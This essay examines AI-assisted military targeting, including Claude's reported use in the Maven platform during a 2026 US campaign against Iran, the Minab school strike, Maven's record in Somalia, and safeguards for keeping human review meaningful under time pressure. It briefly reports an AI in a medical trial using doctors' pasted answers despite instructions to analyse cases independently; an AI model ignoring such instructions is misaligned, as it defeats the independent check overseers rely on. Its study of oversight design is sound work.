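The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude inside the Maven targeting platform to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons.

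One thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each target depends on how many people were reviewing at once. With 50 reviewers working at any given time, each target could have had 72 minutes of one person's attention. With five, it would have had about seven minutes. Central Command has not published the number of reviewers. Planners had prepared some files long before the war, so some of the checking may have happened years earlier.

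Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his forces used AI tools to sift data and said the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That assurance would hold whether the human review took an hour or ten seconds.

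The pressure on reviewers may be greatest after the opening days. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior official who had worked on deploying AI in combat says that after about two weeks a force works through its prepared target list and commanders start demanding new targets. A target file opened the same day has not had the checking that the prepared targets had, so the quality of review could get worse even as the daily number of strikes falls. However, the campaign's most notorious error came on the first day and involved a site that had been on file for years.

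### The school at Minab

On 28 February, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood beside a naval base, on land that had once been part of the base. In March, Defense One (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported the findings of a preliminary Pentagon investigation. It found that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change.

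Bloomberg published a fuller account in September, citing officials involved in an unreleased internal review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline overstates AI's role, because the text lists reliance on AI as only one of several failures.

| Suggested cause | What the accounts report | What remains unknown |
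|---|---|---|
| Old data | Databases still listed the site as military. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch | Who last reviewed the file, and when |
| Hurried review | Preparing target lists took minutes instead of hours | How long anyone spent on this target |
| Reliance on Maven | Some Central Command staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence | Whether those staff handled this target, and whether AI proposed it |
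| Fewer specialists | Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site | Whether a full team would have reached this site in time |

The evidence for old data is the strongest, because early and late accounts agree on it and commercial images support it. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a system that did not feed the main intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a *Los Angeles Times* report, treats the missed note and the unconnected systems as the investigation's two central findings.

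The missed note complicates the argument about time, because reviewers needed a different source more than they needed a long review. A reviewer could have spent an hour in the main database and found nothing wrong, while one who opened a recent satellite image would probably have seen the football pitch within minutes. Haste may still have mattered, because a hurried person is less likely to check other sources, but the public accounts do not show that it had this effect.

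If staff left the file alone because Maven gave no warning, they made an error of omission. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was at fault. Palantir may never have promised the check that some staff assumed the earlier version was making.

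In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were at fault rather than AI. This conflicts less with Bloomberg's account than it seems to, because relying on software for a check it does not perform is a human mistake.

This kind of error can also happen without AI or a rushed target list. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, compares Minab with an August 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, including seven children. A drone crew had watched the targeted car for about eight hours, and everyone involved still misread what they saw.

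Members of Congress demanded the Minab findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September a Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the matter was still under investigation, although officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, noted then that Washington had still not publicly accepted responsibility. Until the report appears, it is fair to say that old data played a part. Officials also blame haste and reliance on Maven, but nobody has shown publicly how either affected the approval of this target.

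### Maven's early years in Somalia

If AI leaves people too little time to check targets, civilian harm might rise after a military adopts it. Shabibi (2026) looked for such a rise in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties. He found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia increased after the AI system Maven was introduced, and he found no evidence that the technology had reduced it.

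The military keeps secret how many strikes Maven's algorithms aided, so Shabibi could not compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not. Instead, he worked from the date Maven arrived in Somalia. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives this as December 2017, when the software reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. Somalia is a useful case because the models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, and because the man who led their integration told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

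But President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and the number of strikes reported by US Africa Command rose from 35 that year to 63 in 2019. More strikes can increase total harm even if the average strike does less. For example, if 30 strikes kill six civilians and 60 strikes kill nine, deaths rise by half while deaths per strike fall by a quarter. Even if deaths per strike rose, the cause could be the looser rules or a shift to targets in towns.

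The analysis is better evidence against the claim that AI makes strikes safer than for the claim that it makes them more dangerous. Officials who promise greater precision should be able to show that harm has fallen somewhere, and Shabibi did not find that it had in Somalia. His results don't show how long anyone reviewed a target.

Shabibi also describes a single strike in which Maven's role is clearer. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that people watching the same area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Barakat, a survivor, the men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven may have been right that there was a vehicle, but the more important question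 was who was in it, which is much harder to answer in the middle of a raid.

### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The Russian news site Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026) repeats the American coverage's closing test, which is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

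The three conditions can fail separately. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but they had only about a minute to decide and their display was misleading. The officer in Abraham's report may have had time he didn't use. At Minab, the missing information was in another system.

The five witnesses listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from universities, research institutes and human rights groups. None came from the Pentagon, so the official answer has to come from statements made elsewhere. President Trump had told *Time* in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America, and Cooper had said much the same. Neither statement answers the witnesses' objection, which concerns the quality of the human decision rather than whether a human makes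 it.

Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time an AI asks a person to approve or veto a particular strike, it is already far too late in the process to look for control. Much has been settled by then, including which sensors to use and which sites to rank. A late check can still work if it brings in new evidence. For example, a current satellite image at the final stage might have stopped the Minab strike.

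Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts the military's point that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight and also target at machine speed. He wants governments to redesign oversight and agree in advance which judgements stay with people. In his example from British practice, a legal adviser asks whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser asks whether they should. A short review might leave too little time for the policy question. Established rules guide the legal answer, but the policy answer depends on allies, local support and the politics of an eventual settlement, so software can do less to speed it up.

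Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems that recommend targets for people to approve. Since the Iran campaign, Congress has moved to require controls on AI used for targeting and planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

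### What records would settle the matter

The most useful records for resolving such disputes would show how long each reviewer spent on each item, which sources the reviewer opened, and what share of items reviewers refused.

An average review time can hide very short reviews. An average of ten minutes across 1,000 targets could mean that reviewers spent about ten minutes on each, or that they spent 20 seconds on each of 900 targets and more than an hour and a half on each of the other 100. An investigator needs the review time for each target and the time spent on it earlier in the process. Even these times may not show how carefully a target was reviewed, because a file may stay open for ten minutes while the officer answers the telephone, and an expert who prepared the same file last week may need only 30 seconds.

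A list of the sources each reviewer opened is harder to misread. It would show whether anyone reviewing the Minab site had looked at an image taken after 2016 or had seen only the old database entry. A reviewer who opened only the machine's summary could not have found a fault in the underlying data, however long the review lasted. Investigators would still have to ask about checks made outside the software, such as a call to another headquarters.

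Of the three figures, the share of targets refused is the easiest to publish and to misuse. A low share can mean that reviewers approve whatever they receive, or that nearly everything they receive is correct. Two hypothetical headquarters, each reviewing 1,000 targets, show the difference.

| | Careful headquarters | Careless headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets received | 20 | 300 |
| Wrong targets refused | 18 | 6 |
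| Correct targets refused | 2 | 14 |
| Refusal rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong targets approved | 2 | 294 |

The two staffs have identical refusal rates, but the careful staff caught 90 percent of the wrong targets, while the careless staff did no better than if it had picked 20 targets at random. Telling them apart requires an estimate of how many targets were wrong to begin with. Independent analysts could provide one by re-examining a random sample, if they are given plenty of time.

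Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute for such a sample. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures describe an older version recognising objects in images, and analysts discard many detections before anyone nominates a target. They therefore don't show that 40 percent of the targets reaching a commander were wrong, which would make a refusal rate of 2 percent strong evidence of poor review. The last reviewer may refuse few targets because colleagues have already rejected many, so the record has to cover refusals at every stage.

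The American military probably could not produce these records for past strikes. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether a particular deadly strike had relied on AI, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without knowing which strikes involved AI, an investigator cannot compare their review times or refusal rates with those of other strikes.

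## Ways to keep checks working at speed

Records of review times and refusals help an investigator afterwards, but a staff with an hour left and many AI-generated drafts to review needs safeguards that work before the order goes out. Most of these safeguards add minutes to the process, and some stop working when time is short.

### Answering before seeing the advice

An officer can write down an answer before the software shows its own. The captain with the march table would work out a time of three hours from the map, then see the software's figure of two and look for the reason for the difference. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can continue. In the puzzle experiment, answering first reduced hurried people's over-reliance but made them about a third slower. At that rate, 45 four-minute reviews would take one officer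 an extra hour.

A trial with doctors found less benefit from answering before seeing the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better. Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for seeing the AI's opinion first. Excluding six doctors who had not followed the procedure, answering first took 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than seeing the AI's opinion first.

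This does not contradict the puzzle results. The AI alone scored 87 percent and doctors without it scored 75, so following its advice usually helped. The trial also measured the quality of diagnoses, not how often doctors rejected wrong advice. Answering before seeing the AI's advice protects people against bad advice, so it helps less when bad advice is rare.

In the transcripts, the AI seemed to draw on the answers that doctors had pasted in with the case, even though it had been told to analyse each case independently. A staff should therefore keep its own answer from the software until the software has produced one. Otherwise, agreement between the two answers will be little evidence that they are right.

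An officer in a hurry can also get around the safeguard by typing a guess just to see the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric risk decisions in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

A headquarters could choose whether staff see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment, depending on the person and the deadline. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants in half by how much they over-relied on the AI. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half that over-relied more were right 55 percent of the time when the advice came first and 70 percent when it came after their own judgment. On easy puzzles they were about as accurate either way, and faster with the advice first. The other half did well with the advice first even on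 hard puzzles.

A staff might therefore ask for a first answer only on hard items, and only from officers who have missed errors before. But the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers knew which puzzles were hard, whereas a staff often learns that a draft was hard only after someone has got it wrong.

### Delays, reasons and deliberate friction

Software can also block an approval until a set time has passed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting engagement, with exceptions allowed for particular missions. In five seconds an officer can read a line on a screen and stop an obvious mistake, but can't open a source image. A longer delay would help only if the officer used it to check the recommendation.

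Small delays can still be useful. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews research in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. Moderate friction helped most. With too little, people skimmed, and too much was a burden. People also adjust their pace to the machine's, so very fast software can rush them into errors even without a deadline.

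Time pressure can outweigh a check that adds only a small delay. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation for testing how psychologists might work with diagnostic AI, found that a confirmation step added a little time to each decision, but a short time budget sped decisions up with or without the step. The step applied to overriding the AI, and it raised acceptance of the AI's diagnoses. Simulated results depend on their designers' assumptions, but a headquarters could easily create the same problem by requiring a written reason to reject a target and only one click to approve it.

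Requiring a reason for approval avoids that problem, but the choice of question matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth was asked no extra question. The assumptions group accepted fewer faulty drafts than the what-if group.

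However, no group did significantly better than people who were given no question, and one of the paper's statistical models linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than no question. The experiment gives little support for adding a question, and even less for adding several. If a staff does add a question, it should probably be about an assumption that an officer can check, such as the speed used to calculate a travel time.

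Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss two more ambitious designs. A reflection machine is software that asks the user questions about a recommendation, such as what other interpretations are possible and what the system may have overlooked. A defeater is a built-in warning that gives the user a reason for doubt, either by showing that the data are unreliable or by presenting evidence for a different conclusion. For the march table, a defeater could warn that the road survey is two years old, or that the last column on this route averaged 20 kilometres an hour.

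Defeaters look better suited to a hurried staff, because the captain could read that second warning in seconds without searching for the evidence. A conversation with a reflection machine takes minutes. But Jovchevski and colleagues recommend both designs for tasks without stringent time pressure. They accept that compulsory reflection can become routine and that people may ignore warnings if there are too many. Their argument is mainly philosophical, so the size of any benefit in a headquarters is unknown.

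The strongest form of friction is a block. In a trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians, prescribing software used a "nearly hard stop" against a risky combination of drugs. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians gave up the order after 57.2 percent of these alerts, compared with 13.5 percent in a group that had only the existing intervention by pharmacists. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received their treatment late. A block on approvals in a headquarters could also cause harmful delays in cases its designers did not foresee, so someone on duty must have the authority to lift it quickly.

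### Fewer options and automatic checks

Capping the number of options the software may submit takes no review time and, as the Air Force figures showed, leaves more time to review each one. The case for a cap rests on this arithmetic rather than on an experimental test.

The cap may remove the right option, a risk that War on the Rocks (2026), an American website on defence, calls the triage trap. In automation bias, officers see the alternatives but give them too little weight. Here the software never shows them the alternatives, and a hurried officer is unlikely to ask what it left out.

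A staff can reduce the risk by insisting that the three plans really differ, as the Army already does for courses of action developed by people. It can also ask to see one plan chosen at random from those the software rejected. If a fault has been causing the software to discard good plans, the extra plan may reveal the fault. Most of the time, the extra plan will be bad and the staff will gain nothing from the minutes spent reviewing it.

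Haste affects automatic checks of simple facts less than any other safeguard. An ordinary program can compare unit names with the list of units, and control measures with the division's order. It can also check that phase lines appear in the right sequence, and check travel times by dividing distances by speeds. These checks cover the four kinds of error that the section chiefs caught at Fort Polk. Someone has to build the program in advance, but each check then takes seconds.

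But the program needs an independent source. If it takes the speed of 30 kilometres an hour from the same table as the planning software, it will confirm the wrong estimate of two hours. It also needs data that headquarters often lack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that requires four long-range missiles. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two each, and two pilots are free. The plan is feasible only if both pilots are qualified for this missile, and if the database doesn't include that information, someone has to call the squadron and ask. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider access to such data a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

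Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that militaries generally lack tools to detect AI failures automatically, and that AI can be wrong while reporting high confidence. A tick beside the unit names shows only that the names are right, but a hurried officer may take it as approval of the whole plan.

Better displays can make the remaining human checks quicker. *AI Watchdog* cites work in which dividing a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped people verify it. A march table that showed the assumed speed and road surface beside each travel time would let the captain find the error without redoing the calculation. Such displays make checking easier at any deadline, but in the drone experiment greater transparency did not offset the effect of haste.

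### A review budget for 45 outputs

Suppose three officers have 60 minutes to review 45 outputs. They have 180 reviewer-minutes, or four minutes for each output. Nine of the outputs could do serious harm if wrong, such as a target near a hospital or the timing of an artillery barrage. The other 36 cover matters such as rest stops and report formats.

The officers could instead spend 12 minutes on each of the nine high-consequence items, which takes 108 minutes. The remaining 72 minutes are enough to check 18 of the 36 low-consequence items for four minutes each. If a check finds 80 percent of errors, the officers will catch 40 percent of those in the low-consequence group, because they check only half of the items.

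The longer checks have to make up for this loss. Suppose one item in nine is wrong, with one error in the high-consequence group and four in the other. Suppose also that a four-minute check finds only 40 percent of high-consequence errors, because a proper check requires a call to another headquarters, and that a 12-minute check finds 80 percent. The even split then catches an average of 0.4 high-consequence errors and 3.2 low-consequence ones, while the sorted budget catches 0.8 and 1.6. The sorted budget catches fewer errors in total, so it is better only if a high-consequence error does more than four times as much harm as a low-consequence one. If the extra eight minutes found nothing new, sorting would make things worse.

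Now the commander needs the order in 30 minutes, which leaves 90 reviewer-minutes.

| Plan | High-consequence items | Low-consequence items | Low-consequence errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, even | 9 for 4 minutes | 36 for 4 minutes | 80% |
| 60 minutes, sorted | 9 for 12 minutes | 18 for 4 minutes | 40% |
| 30 minutes, even | 9 for 2 minutes | 36 for 2 minutes | Depends on what a 2-minute check can find |
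| 30 minutes, full checks first | 6 for 12 minutes, 3 unchecked | 3 for 4 minutes | 7% |
| 30 minutes, both groups cut by half | 9 for 6 minutes | 9 for 4 minutes | 20% |

None of the 30-minute plans gives as much protection as the full hour. Each officer has time for only two 12-minute checks, so three of the nine high-consequence items will go out unchecked unless the staff holds them back. Six-minute checks would cover all nine, but they may be useless if the call to the other headquarters takes eight minutes. The staff then has to either tell the commander that it can send six checked items now and three later, or find more reviewers. Three more officers would restore the 180 reviewer-minutes available in the full hour.

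The officers should choose the low-consequence sample at random, because hurried people will otherwise pick the items that are easiest to check. A random sample also lets them estimate how many errors are in the items nobody opened. If they find three errors in 18 items, and checking catches 80 percent of errors, they should expect nearly four more in the other 18 items and should check those items too if they can.

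A smaller sample is much more likely to miss errors. If five of the 36 items are wrong, a sample of 18 will reveal no errors about 7 percent of the time. With a sample of nine, the chance of finding none is still about 6 percent even if 11 items are wrong.

If the database lists a school as a military building, software that sorts by the database will put the school in the wrong group before anyone checks it. Officers should therefore sort by what would happen if the entry were wrong, not by the software's confidence in it.

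The stakes label may also affect how carefully people check. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had online workers use AI advice to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. On items marked low-stakes, workers paid by results were worse at resisting wrong advice than workers on fixed pay. The effect was very small, and participants were right only about half the time. A different paper with the same main title, *Raising the Stakes* (2025), found that people deliberated longer when the stakes were higher but also tended to defer more to wrong advice. Because the evidence is mixed, the easiest precaution is to hide the label from whoever checks a sampled item.

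### A named person for each product

The three captains from Fort Polk, writing for the Modern War Institute, want every brigade, before adopting AI, to name a validator for each class of product. The intelligence officer might validate the paragraph on the enemy, for example, and the logistics officer the fuel table. They also want a single authoritative data source and version control, because checking the third draft does not protect a battalion that receives the fourth. In their view, a brigade that adopts AI without these arrangements is worse off than one without AI.

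Their evidence comes from one exercise, but an older experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, as reported by Jovchevski and colleagues, supports part of the idea. People held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of commission and omission. People held accountable only for a separate tracking task did not benefit. A validator should therefore be accountable for the fuel table's accuracy rather than its timeliness.

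Naming validators adds few minutes in total but can create a queue. If 20 of the 45 outputs concern artillery and only the fire support officer may approve them, that officer needs 80 minutes at four minutes each. The order will be late even though validators had enough time on average. Each validator needs a deputy who knows the subject, or a hurried staff will let anyone who is free approve the outputs.

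Validators also get tired. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress deplete. It advises people to save their judgement for the decisions that need it and to withdraw when it runs out, adding that "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision". Under the review budget, validators would therefore do the nine important checks first.

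CSET recommends that units also appoint a responsible AI officer to document flaws in the software and mistakes by its users. These records would help a staff decide how large a sample it needs and help validators see where the software has gone wrong before.

### Rules written before the operation

Units should decide ahead of time which checks can be skipped, so that a tired staff doesn't have to. The captains would ban AI from writing the commander's intent, choosing the decisive operation or producing anything that requires a commander's approval, unless a human explicitly validates it. They want units to put these limits into their standing procedures in advance. CSET similarly recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use the software. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, offers five draft procedures that units can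 adapt while they wait for formal doctrine.

A rule takes almost no time to apply, but the full check it requires may take a lot, so the rule has to specify what happens when time runs out. In one drone experiment, the software's answer became final if the participant was too slow. For a target near a protected site, the rule could instead be that the target is refused unless it has been checked. A commander under pressure can still waive the rule, so the unit should record each waiver and who granted it.

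For some threats, it makes sense to let an autonomous system act by default. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* gives the example of delegating the whole targeting cycle to such a system, but only against a limited set of targets such as incoming missiles and drones. People make that decision in advance, when they have time to consider how the system might mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

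An article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, argues against fixed control points. It says the advantage is shifting to forces that can act at the speed of computers, so commanders should change where humans step in as the conflict changes. It would keep direct human control for decisions where legal clarity or the risk of escalation matters most. Rules can allow such changes if they state the conditions in advance. A commander who decides case by case will have to choose how much checking to do when the pressure to do less is greatest.

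### Deadlines that can move

Any delay can lead to deaths or loss of the initiative. A battalion that gets its order late loses time to prepare, and while one side checks a target, the enemy can move it or fire first. The rule for when a check is worth the time includes these risks, and under it, acting without a check is sometimes better.

Some deadlines come from a briefing schedule or a long-standing habit, such as the 72-hour cycle for air strikes, rather than from the enemy. If software cuts the scheduling in that cycle from 12 hours to three, a commander can add an hour of review and still save eight.

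Armies also slow down on purpose. An article on the British military website Wavell Room describes "tactical patience", a technique for reducing civilian casualties in which forces wait to see more, understand more and develop more options. It warns that faster software does not automatically provide this patience, because people need time to understand a situation throughout the process, not only at the final decision. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot legally use the lack of time to excuse failing to take precautions.

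A staff can ask who set a deadline and what would happen if it took another ten minutes. It should ask for the extra time if the deadline is the commander's usual morning briefing, but if a missile is in flight, only automatic checks and rules written in advance will help.

More time or faster software will achieve little if everyone's duties stay the same. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that faster processes rarely improve operations significantly unless decision roles, validation responsibilities and oversight change too. This is their judgement, not a measured result, but arithmetic supports it. Suppose software cuts the drafting of 45 outputs from an hour to five minutes, but one operations officer must still approve them all. At four minutes each, the approvals take three hours, so the officer either holds up the order or signs without reading. If section chiefs may approve the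 36 low-consequence items, the operations officer has nine left, which take 36 minutes.

The section chiefs need time for this work, and commanders have to value it. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers exercise judgement or treat it as a delay.
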